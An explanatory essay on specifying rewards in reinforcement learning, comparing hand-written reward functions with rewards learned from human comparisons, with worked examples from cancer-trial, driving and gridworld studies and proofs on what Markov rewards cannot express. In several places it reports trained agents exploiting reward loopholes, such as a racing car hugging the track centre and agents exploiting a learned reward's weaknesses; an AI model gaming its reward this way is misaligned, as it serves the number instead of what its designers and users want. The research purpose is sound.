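# Specifying rewards by querying people: what it captures that numeric reward functions miss, and when it does worse

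## Reward functions, queries and reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring a higher total reward. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer need not know how to solve the problem, only how to rate a solution. This is much of the method's appeal, but it also causes problems, because the agent will pursue whatever the rating favours, including things the designer never thought about.

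Designers can write a reward function themselves, as a formula with terms and weights, or they can ask people about the agent's behaviour and fit a function to the answers. The second approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through the training of large language models. A common argument for it is that people's answers convey safety constraints and expert judgement that a handwritten formula leaves out.

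### A robot and a carpet

A household robot has to cross a room and turn off a switch. The short route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot may dirty, and the long route goes around it. This example is simplified from Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, where the agent does not know whether its user minds a dirty carpet and may ask. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a similar case, in which an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box over it because its model of the task contains no penalty for doing so.

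At any moment the robot is in some situation, or state: its position, whether the carpet is clean, whether the switch is on. A policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. When the robot follows its policy from the door to the switch, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A reward function gives each state and action a number, and the return is the total of those numbers along the trajectory. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard form:

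return = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose the short way, across the carpet, takes two minutes and the long way takes five. A designer who writes the reward might subtract 1 point per minute and w points for soiling the carpet. Without discounting, the total reward is −2 − w for the short way and −5 for the long way, so the robot crosses the carpet whenever w is below 3. Somebody has to choose w, which sets how many minutes a clean carpet is worth. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier complaint about how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

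The robot's route depends on both the weight w and the discount factor γ. With w at 2.5 and no discounting, crossing the carpet returns −4.5 and going round returns −5, so the robot crosses. If γ is 0.9 per minute and the soiling happens in the first minute, crossing returns −4.4 and going round returns about −4.1, so the robot goes round. The designer changed only γ, which many people would regard as a technical setting.

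### The query loop

The other approach is to ask a person about behaviour instead of writing down w. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that most later work follows in outline, and its experiments made the method practical for large neural networks. For the robot, the loop works as follows.

1. Sample behaviour. The robot acts under its current policy, which at the start is close to random, and the system records the trajectories.
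2. Ask. The system picks two pieces of behaviour and shows them to a person, who says which is better. Christiano and colleagues used video clips of one to two seconds. The person could also call the two equally good, or decline to compare them.
3. Fit. A learning algorithm adjusts a reward model, a function that takes a state and action and outputs a number, until its totals for the clips agree as well as possible with the answers so far.
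4. Train. The robot practises against the reward model exactly as it would against a written reward.
5. Ask again. The new policy produces new behaviour, which supplies new pairs to show.

The third step saves labour. A deep reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score, so the reward model scores the rest.

The last step matters because the robot's behavior changes during training. The early answers cover only its clumsy first attempts. Later it may do something no early clip contained, such as dragging the carpet aside, and the reward model will still assign that a reward, with no evidence to base it on. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering answers throughout training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. To choose which pairs of clips to ask about,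 they trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and it made results worse on some tasks.

In their scheme, if the person marks two clips as equal, the answer counts as half a vote for each. If the person says that the two cannot be compared, the system discards the answer, so a user's stated refusal to trade carpets against minutes has no effect on the reward.

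### From answers to numbers

To fit a reward model to comparisons, one needs an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two pieces of behaviour. If the totals are equal, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, as Christiano and colleagues note: there, too, the difference between two scores serves as an estimate of how often one side beats the other. Fitting means choosing the reward model under which the recorded answers are most probable.

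Suppose the reward model in the carpet example subtracts *a* per minute and *c* for a soiled carpet, with both numbers unknown and no discounting. If people compare the two-minute carpet route with the five-minute detour many times and choose the detour in 88% of cases, the gap in favour of the detour must be about 2, so c − 3a = 2. If they split evenly when the detour takes eight minutes, then c − 6a = 0. Solving the two equations gives a = 2/3 and c = 4, so one soiled carpet counts the same as six extra minutes, a figure that nobody stated. One could check the fitted model with a detour of six and a half minutes, for which the gap is 1 and people should choose the detour 73% of the time.

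Real reward models seldom have just two parameters. The model in Christiano and colleagues' work was a neural network that took in the agent's observations and actions, so nobody had to decide beforehand that "carpet" needed its own term. This is probably the most attractive feature of querying for catching missed constraints, since a person who sees a muddy carpet in a clip may object even if the designer forgot to give the carpet a weight.

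The formula also makes the strong assumption that inconsistency in people's answers reflects the strength of their preference. It interprets an 88% majority as a moderate preference, when it could equally be a strong one combined with some careless clicking. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, the predicted agreement never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward.

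Hand-written reward functions and reward models both output numbers, and the training algorithm uses a −4 the same way whether a designer wrote it or a model learned it from a thousand comparisons. They differ in where the numbers come from. A person's answer to a query can also be a number. Kaufmann and colleagues list scalar ratings as a type of feedback, along with comparisons, corrections and remarks in ordinary language, so a user who gives a route seven out of ten has answered a query, just like one who prefers it to another route. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings because people found comparisons easier in some domains.

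The designer who writes w = 3 is also answering a question, one she has asked herself about weights. She sees the behaviour those weights produce only after training, whereas the person answering queries judges the behaviour itself and never sees a weight.

### Two jobs of reward

The reward defines what the robot should do, but it also helps the robot learn to do it. A robot that receives a single point for turning off the switch, and nothing before that, may wander for a very long time without discovering the point. Designers therefore add hints, such as a small bonus for reaching the right doorway. Abel and colleagues describe these two roles as defining the task and laying "bread crumbs" towards it.

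A simulation by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, shows how far the best reward function can differ from the designer's goal. Their agent lived for 75,000 time steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and scored each by the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Thirst affected this score only because a thirsty agent could not eat. Yet the best reward function penalised the agent more for being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) than for being hungry but not thirsty (−0.01), and every reward function that beat the best one ignoring thirst also penalised thirst. Performance peaked when the difference between the two penalties was 0.04, and some reward functions that made the agent thirsty far less often led to lower scores. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient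 Ascent*, state the general lesson that when an agent is limited in what it can achieve, its designer can gain by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

The agent receives a single stream of numbers and cannot tell a hint from a goal. Roy observes that a reward must help the agent learn efficiently and also lead it to do what the designer intended, and that these two demands often conflict. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state worth 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone worth -1 per step, and from the stepping stone it can reach a goal worth a large amount M, after which it returns to a long wait. The right policy passes through the stepping stone to the goal. But if the reward function credits the stepping stone with a twentieth of M,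 and the wait is long enough, the agent maximizes that reward by staying on the stepping stone forever. It then loses a point of true reward at every step, which is the worst possible result.

Designers risk this mistake whenever they add a hint to a written reward, and querying people can lead to it too. A person who prefers the clip of the robot at the doorway probably does so because the doorway leads to the switch, yet the standard fitting method treats the doorway itself as rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people answer by what they expect to follow, and compare single steps from the same starting point, then with enough data (and comparisons that link all the states) the fitted reward matches the expected future value up to a constant. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and expected future value. The theorem assumes that people answer this way,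 which is plausible but not something the proof establishes.

The distinction also affects how to interpret results where querying does better. Christiano and colleagues report that on some tasks an agent trained on human answers outscored one trained on the task's own reward function, and they suggest that the answers may have produced a better-shaped reward. The written reward defined success on those tasks, so the human answers helped the agent learn, and the result is not evidence that the written reward had missed a preference.

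### The claim and its parts

The claim is that querying people captures safety constraints and expert judgement that written reward functions miss. This combines several questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A reward function may misstate a preference only because the designer wrote the wrong number. For example, the user might accept a soiled carpet to save six minutes, but the designer wrote three. More care might prevent such mistakes. People may also be better at writing rewards than is often assumed. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people with no AI expertise to specify behaviour in simple tasks, either by stating a goal or by assigning rewards. The participants did about equally well with both, although they strongly preferred goals. This is evidence against the assumption that laypeople cannot write rewards,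 but it shows little beyond that, because the study did not test querying and written rewards probably work best in simple tasks.

A reward function that assigns a number to each state and action may be unable to express some preferences, such as that a robot must never soil the carpet, whatever the saving, or that it may do so once a week. Abel and colleagues distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the signal that conveys it to the agent, and they prove that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. If a preference is of that kind, replacing the designer with many respondents doesn't help as long as their answers are used to train a reward model of the same form.

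The robot's user can only object to what a query shows her, so her answers may not reveal a preference even when it can be expressed. For example, none of the clips may include the carpet, or two seconds of video may be too short to show the mud.

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor training target. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the model is fitted to compare trajectories accurately but is then used in training to produce new ones, and that this mismatch can lead to inferior policies. A fair comparison with hand-written reward functions should also give both methods equal time. An hour of a person's answers will often lead to better behaviour than a reward function written in five minutes, but it is harder to establish, and more useful to know, whether it does better than one that a designer has spent an hour testing and revising.

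## Why people write down the wrong numbers

Most written rewards are weighted sums, like the one for minutes and soiled carpets. Any two weights set an exchange rate, the amount of one good the agent will give up for a unit of the other, whether or not the designer considered it. A good left out of the sum has a weight of zero, so the agent will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in reward.

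Only the ratios between weights determine which policy is best, so multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the best policy. A penalty is large only relative to the other weights, so a designer who gives the worst outcome a big negative number still has to compare it with everything else in the sum. Some preferences don't fit any set of weights, but the mistakes below involved preferences that do.

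### Four cures for one death

*Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) proposed using reinforcement learning to discover treatment plans, and tested the idea on 1,000 simulated patients who received monthly doses of chemotherapy for six months. The algorithm had to learn which dose to give based on tumour size and the toxicity so far. Its reward was −60 when a patient died and +15 when a patient was cured, with further terms for changes in wellness and tumour size. The authors explain that death carries a high penalty because survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials, and that a cure deserves a relatively high bonus. They don't explain why the penalty is 60 rather than 40 or 600.

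They added up the rewards without discounting, so if each cure earns its bonus once and the other terms stay equal, four more cures offset one more death (4 × 15 − 60 = 0). Suppose that out of 100 patients a harsh regimen cures 40 while 10 die, and a mild regimen cures 20 while 6 die. The harsh regimen scores 600 − 600 = 0 and the mild one 300 − 360 = −60, so the algorithm recommends the harsh one. If they had written −80 for a death, the scores would be −200 and −180, and the algorithm would recommend the mild one.

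Four to one could be a reasonable rate, since a cure presumably prevents a death after the six months, and some patients with a fatal disease would accept worse odds. But Zhao and colleagues never discuss the rate itself, and a doctor who read that death carried "a high penalty" would probably not notice that she was agreeing to it. No real patient was at risk, because they treated only virtual patients, using a tumour model they describe as generic.

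Designers also reuse each other's rates. *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward, taken from an earlier paper, in which the death of one healthy cell cancels the deaths of five cancer cells. This seems to be normal practice. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners about their latest reward function, and 15 said they had started from one somebody else had written.

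### Crash rates in published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, looked for such errors in research on self-driving cars. They gathered every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from venues that specialise in driving, 19 in total. They arbitrarily picked ten to study closely, wrote to the authors for missing details, and applied eight checks to the reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

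| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Hints about how to drive, mixed into the reward | 13 of 19 papers |
| Ranking that contradicts a clear human preference | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| More tolerance of risk than people have | 9 of 9, one of them for a racing game |
| Loopholes that the agent learned to use | No catastrophic case, one milder one |
| Missing outcomes | 10 of 10, by the researchers' own judgement |
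| Double counting of an outcome | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The ranking check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions with enough detail for the calculation give the car that crashes a higher total reward.

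For example, the reward function in the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for damage, which Knox and colleagues record as a score between 0 and 1. On a one-kilometre route, a car that is wrecked halfway gets about 500 points, while a parked car gets none. The main penalty for crashing is that the run ends, so the car loses the points it could have earned on the second half of the route. That gives a competent car a reason to avoid crashing, but a car that can't drive safely still scores more by driving until it crashes than by staying parked.

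For the risk check, the researchers asked how often a car could crash before it would do better to stay parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

total(parked) = p × total(success) + (1 − p) × total(crash).

Isele and colleagues, for example, trained a car to cross intersections with a reward of +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. Ignoring the small time penalty, a car that crashes on one attempt in eleven and gets across on the other ten averages 0, the same as a car that never sets off.

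Under all nine reward functions, driving scores at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashes as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues estimated this teenager's crash rate from police-reported collisions, multiplied by 37 for the effect of alcohol. The strictest of the nine subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second, which is 25,500 points at 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h. It also subtracts 1 point for each second of driving, so hitting a pedestrian at that speed counts the same as arriving seven hours late, even though the penalty looks severe. The researchers estimate that, under this reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager before staying parked became the better choice.

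These research papers date from before 2022 and don't show what carmakers use. There is also an argument for low collision penalties. An agent crashes constantly early in training, and with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn that it is too dangerous to drive and never move again. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right, though it assumes the designer knows the true value.

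### Thirty designers and a small grid

The driving papers show the reward functions that designers published, but not how they arrived at them. Booth and colleagues watched 30 people from four American research universities design reward functions. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could, and was paid $40 with a possible $10 bonus.

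The task was a 200-step version of the food-and-water grid from Singh and colleagues' simulation, with the same goal of avoiding hunger and the same rule that a thirsty agent can't eat. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each possible state: both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

A simple correct answer was to give 1 point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97% of the participants added hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

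The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the policy for the simple reward did. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed, but only 14 passed when food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants had misstated the task.

One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and 1 for neither. This ranking of the conditions seems sensible, but the best policy under these numbers is to keep drinking and never eat, because an agent at the water can collect 0.3 points at every step, while a trip to the food risks the −1. Most participants (83%) reasoned by ranking the conditions, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

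Booth and colleagues also asked whether participants had fitted their reward functions to one learning algorithm. For the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, they retrained agents on every attempt with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded attempt clearly beat the final choice under at least one algorithm. In one case, the agent trained with the discarded reward function stayed fed for about 28 steps per run, compared with 0.2 for the agent trained with the final one.

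The 68% is probably too high. "Clearly" meant a margin of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 runs, or four steps in 200, and each discarded attempt had three chances to win by that much. A separate computer experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did when training with them, then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The scores cover all of training, so a reward function could fall in the ranking just because the agent learned more slowly from it. Even so, a designer who tunes her numbers with one setting has little reason to expect them to work well with another.

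### The argument for asking instead

Findings like these support an argument for querying that runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers recognise good behaviour when they see it.
2. They cannot state the exchange rates that would produce it.
3. Training finds whatever behaviour the mistaken rates favour.
4. It is therefore better to ask people about behaviour than to have them write weights.

People recognise good behaviour in obvious cases, such as when they compare a parked car with a crashed one. They are less reliable when a fault is rare or appears only in situations they haven't watched. The participants in the grid study could watch their agents and follow the true score on a graph, but every new agent got a random layout, and many people settled on numbers that worked only in the easy layouts. People can't judge crash rates by watching, because a car that crashes every 10,000 kilometres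 looks the same as one that crashes every 500,000 on any drive a person has time to watch. A query that shows someone a video clip has the same limitation.

The grid task and the driving research don't show that people are unable to state exchange rates. Participants in the grid task had no conflicting values to weigh, since the researchers had told them that the only goal was to avoid hunger. They knew what they wanted but misjudged what behaviour their numbers would produce. There is also no sign that the driving researchers tried and failed to say how many metres of progress a collision was worth. The eight teams that described their process had adjusted their numbers until the car learned to drive.

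Institutions do state such rates when they have to. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and Knox and colleagues suggest writing driving rewards in money for this reason. They admit that some items are hard to price. The penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours in court and possibly prison, with no obvious conversion between them.

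It is more defensible to say that designers rarely work out the rates they have written and are poor at predicting the resulting behaviour. This is a good reason to change how people design rewards, but better checks would address the problem as well as queries would.

A wrong rate does harm in training only where it changes a choice. In the carpet example, any weight below 3 sends the robot across the carpet, so a designer who writes 1 when the right number is 2.5 loses nothing until the robot moves to a home where the detour takes only two extra minutes. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect the teams had tuned them away. They did find a milder case, a racing car that worsened its racing line by keeping to the middle of the track because its reward penalized distance from the centre. Outside driving, 7 of the 24 practitioners in Booth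 and colleagues' survey had seen their latest agent exploit a loophole. Poor training can also hide a bad reward. When a trained car crashes often, readers usually can't tell whether the reward or the learning algorithm is at fault, so better algorithms would expose more bad rewards.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need more support, because a reward model also has exchange rates. The answers in the carpet example produced a rate of six minutes per carpet, and nobody had checked whether the user would endorse it. Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they recommend applying nearly all of the same checks to learned rewards.

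### Repairing the weights

Mistakes in the first draft of a reward function matter less if designers train an agent, look at the result and adjust the reward. Of the 24 practitioners, 22 had used this kind of trial and error on their latest reward function. Most of them judged it by watching the trained agent. Only two had scored example trajectories, although this takes a few minutes, needs no training, and would have exposed every reward function that ranks a crash above a parked car.

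Knox and colleagues object to tuning because it fits the numbers to one algorithm and one test setting, with unknown effects elsewhere. They make exceptions for tuning hints that are kept separate from the true reward, and for revising the true reward when an agent's behaviour changes the designer's mind about what she wants. Such a revision is much like answering a query, since the designer looks at behaviour and says what is wrong with it.

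Another repair is to stop asking for one set of numbers that works everywhere. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people write a separate reward function for each environment, and then combined them statistically. Their method treats each written reward as evidence about a true reward that the designer has in mind. It assumes that

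P(written reward | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × R),

where R is the true reward of the behaviour that the written one produces in that environment, and β stands for how competent the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities across environments, together with a prior, shows which true rewards are most plausible, and the robot plans with their average.

Suppose that in one home the detour around the carpet takes three extra minutes, and the designer adjusts w until the robot goes around. In another home the detour takes eight extra minutes, and she adjusts w until the robot crosses the carpet. She might have written 100 in the first home and 0.1 in the second. These numbers contradict each other, but the method uses only the behaviour they produce, which implies that the true w is probably between 3 and 8.

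Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing one reward for all of them at once. They tested 30 crowd workers on grid navigation and 60 on a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average, and the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible in new environments was 69.8% smaller. The statistical inference alone doesn't explain the gain, because separate design still did better when the researchers applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards.

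The advantage of designing rewards separately for each environment depends on splitting a hard problem into easier ones. It largely disappeared when each environment contained only two of the relevant features, and when each contained all of them, since the designer then had to balance everything at once anyway. With three, seven or nine environments, separate design did not save a significant amount of time. Participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, because the researchers showed them the desired path and asked for numbers that would produce it. The study therefore measures how well people turn known behaviour into weights, which they did much better one environment at a time.

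Neither repair shows a designer which of her numbers matter. In a review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026; not the Zhao behind the cancer trial) urges researchers to find out by varying the reward and reporting what changes. Zhao treats this as a main analysis because the weights embed judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. If small changes lead to a very different policy, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". Zhao adds that learning rewards from people's preferences may make specification easier but doesn't remove the value judgement, and that a large penalty is no substitute for a firm clinical rule.

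In the earlier example of two cancer regimens, the harsh one brings 20 more cures and 4 more deaths. If a cure earns 15 points, the harsh regimen scores higher as long as the penalty for a death is less than 75. A researcher who reports this threshold lets doctors and patients discuss whether five cures are worth one death, a question that the recommendation alone would have hidden. However, the work grows quickly with the number of terms. CARLA's reward has five weights and so four independent ratios, and trying just five values of each would take 625 training runs.

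## Preferences that no single reward function can state

Better numbers would have fixed the rewards in the cancer trial and the driving papers, but no choice of numbers can express some other preferences. People who say that human preferences are too nuanced to write down often treat these two problems as one.

### Six kinds of nuance

The standard reward function, a Markov reward, depends only on the current state and action. The table lists six meanings of "nuance", with a household robot example for each.

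| Kind of nuance | Example | Can a Markov reward express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown exchange rate | The user can't say how many minutes a clean carpet is worth | Yes, once somebody finds the number |
| Dependence on context | Mud matters more when guests are coming | Yes, if the state records the context |
| Threshold or priority | Damage on at most one day in ten and, within that limit, as many errands as possible | No, apart from trivial cases |
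| Dependence on history | One muddy carpet a week is fine, two are not | Only if the state records the history |
| Attitude to risk | A certain five-minute trip is better than an even chance of two or seven minutes | Only if the state records the total so far, and sometimes not even then |
| A feature nobody can name | The robot moves in a way that looks careless | Yes, if the state contains what the person sees |

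Exchange rates, context and unnamed features are hard, but not impossible, to write into a reward function. For example, if the robot's state includes the user's calendar, the designer can add a separate penalty for mud on days with guests, but she has to think of it first. Querying helps most clearly with careless movement, which a person may recognise without being able to define. A designer can't give a weight to something she can't name, or include it in a rubric (a written list of grading criteria).

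Context is harder to handle when it concerns what the building makes possible. Suppose the robot must never enter a place it can't get back out of. A designer who knows the house can list the traps and penalise each one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such requirements modal, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. They prove that a suitable reward function exists for each known environment, but that no single one works in every environment if the requirement depends on the surroundings. So a designer who doesn't know where the robot will work can state the rule in a sentence but can't write a reward function that captures it wherever the robot is used.

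### The same direction, and one warm room

Abel and colleagues define a task by having the designer sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies achieve the highest possible expected return from the starting state and all the others achieve less. They prove that some tasks have no Markov reward function that expresses them, and that this is also true when the designer ranks policies or trajectories instead of sorting policies.

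In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. The state records only the agent's position. Suppose a reward function made "always right" and "always up" equally good, and better than any mixture, wherever the agent started. Moving right and moving up would then both be best choices on every square. An agent that alternated between them would make a best choice at every step, so it would earn just as much. The reward function can't penalise the turn, because the agent's position doesn't show which way it came.

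The words "wherever the agent started" matter because a reward function could produce the intended behavior if the agent always started on the same square. It could give 1 point for any first move, then 1 point for moving right on the squares to the right of the start, 1 point for moving up on the squares above it, and so on, with nothing for turning. This reward function still fails Abel and colleagues' definition, but only because a policy also specifies moves on squares the agent never reaches, and those moves don't affect its return.

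Their two-state example doesn't have this weakness. The agent alternates between two states and has the same two actions in each. It should take each action in exactly one state, a pattern that logicians call exclusive or, or XOR. For instance, a robot goes back and forth between the kitchen and the bedroom, and the user wants it to heat exactly one of them, no matter which. Let V be the return if it heats neither room, and let k and b be the amounts that heating the kitchen and the bedroom add. The four policies then earn:

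- neither room: V
- kitchen only: V + k
- bedroom only: V + b
- both rooms: V + k + b

For heating either room alone to earn more than heating neither, k and b must both be positive. But then heating both rooms earns the most. The argument holds whatever the numbers are and wherever they come from.

If the user also accepted two cold rooms, a designer could make k and b slightly negative. Every acceptable policy would then score higher than heating both rooms, so the ranking would match the limit of one warm room, but the trained robot would leave both cold.

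To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies aren't a sample of what people want, so these proportions are weak evidence about real tasks. The test may be more useful. It turns the designer's requirements into linear inequalities and either returns a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It runs efficiently, but it needs a full model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies.

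### Adding history to the state

The obvious remedy in both examples is to include the earlier action in the state. The reward function can then give reward for repeating the agent's last move, or for doing the opposite of what the robot did in the other room.

A reward machine does this systematically. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as a machine that has a small set of internal states, moves between them as the agent acts, and applies a different reward function for each move. To allow one muddy carpet a week, the machine needs two states, "not yet used" and "used", and a reset every Monday.

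Recording more facts in the state makes learning harder, because each one multiplies the number of states the agent has to learn about. Abel and colleagues doubt that a reward based on the full history is a reasonable target for learning. The designer also has to know which facts to record, and can forget to record the last move just as they can forget to give the carpet a weight.

The same remedy works for many attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate's example is someone who prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. With a square root, the certain 5 points are worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But rewards arrive step by step, while the curve applies to their sum. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable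 trajectories in the same order, the returns from one are the returns from the other multiplied by a constant and shifted. (They assume a discount factor of at least 0.5, which is nearly always true in practice.) Applying a curve to the returns from one Markov reward therefore never gives the returns from another.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that receives a first reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 as its second. If the designer dislikes variation enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, so the steady total is better if the designer subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance. The agent must remember its first reward to follow this policy, which it can do if its state includes that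 reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points to recent work that adds a similar quantity to the state so that an agent can aim to keep its return within a range.

### A floor under safety

Thresholds are a harder case. Suppose a robot can follow one of three policies, and each day is a separate run. Safety is the share of days on which it damages nothing, and speed is the number of errands it runs per day. The user wants safety of at least 0.9 and, given that, as many errands as possible, so policy B should win. A written reward might pay w points for a day without damage and 1 point per errand:

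| Policy | Safety | Errands per day | Score if w = 50 | Score if w = 190 | Score if w = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 48.5 | 181.5 | 381 |
| B | 0.90 | 5 | 50 | 176 | 365 |
| C | 0.85 | 20 | 62.5 | 181.5 | 360 |

B scores higher than A if 0.90w + 5 > 0.95w + 1, so w must be below 80. B scores higher than C if 0.90w + 5 > 0.85w + 20, so w must be above 300. No value of w satisfies both conditions. C scores highest when w is below 190, and A scores highest when it is above, so a designer who adjusts w will see the robot jump from reckless to timid but never behave the way she wants.

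Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 largely rules out finding a cleverer formula that succeeds where a weighted sum fails. Suppose a designer has several reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns under those functions. If some single Markov reward produces the same ranking of all policies, then so does a weighted sum of the original reward functions. Skalse and Abate compare this result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's welfare must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

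Their Corollary 5 applies the theorem to a safety floor. The rule ranks policies below the floor by safety and policies that meet it by speed, and puts every policy that meets it above every policy that doesn't. No single Markov reward gives this ranking, except in three cases where the floor makes no real difference: safety and speed already rank all policies alike, no policy gets above the floor, or no policy falls below it.

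A single reward function can't express strict priorities either, by their Corollary 2, but this matters less in practice. If the user put safety first and counted errands only to break ties, A would be the right choice among the three policies, and any w above 190 selects it. No weight can stand in for the floor, but a very large one can stand in for a strict priority when there are only a few policies to choose from, even though it can't reproduce the full ranking.

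A safety level of 0.9 is hard to express as a reward because it is a property of many days. On a single day the robot either damages something or doesn't, and that day's reward can't depend on how the other days turn out. A designer could replace the 0.9 floor with an allowance, such as one damaged item in any ten days, and record the count in the state. But this would limit the damage that actually occurs rather than its probability.

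If the robot tossed a coin each morning to choose between A and C, it would average 0.90 for safety and 10.5 errands, which meets the floor and beats B. Anyone who cares only about the average should want this. A weight of exactly 190 permits it because A, C and every mixture of them tie, but the tie also means that training may settle on C alone. A user who dislikes the coin toss because half her days would be as dangerous as under C wants a limit on the risk she faces on any given day, rather than a floor on the average. It's worth finding that out before training the robot.

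### When a single reward is enough

Many researchers in reinforcement learning have accepted what they call the reward hypothesis: that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out what has to be true of a person's preferences for this to hold. They consider preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives various histories with various probabilities, and they allow the discount factor to vary from step to step. A Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

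- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. She never declines to compare them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she still does when each is mixed in equal proportion with the same third lottery.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
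- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the first four conditions standard in economics. By themselves, these conditions guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history, where the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the person's utility. With the fifth condition, the reward no longer needs to depend on earlier steps.

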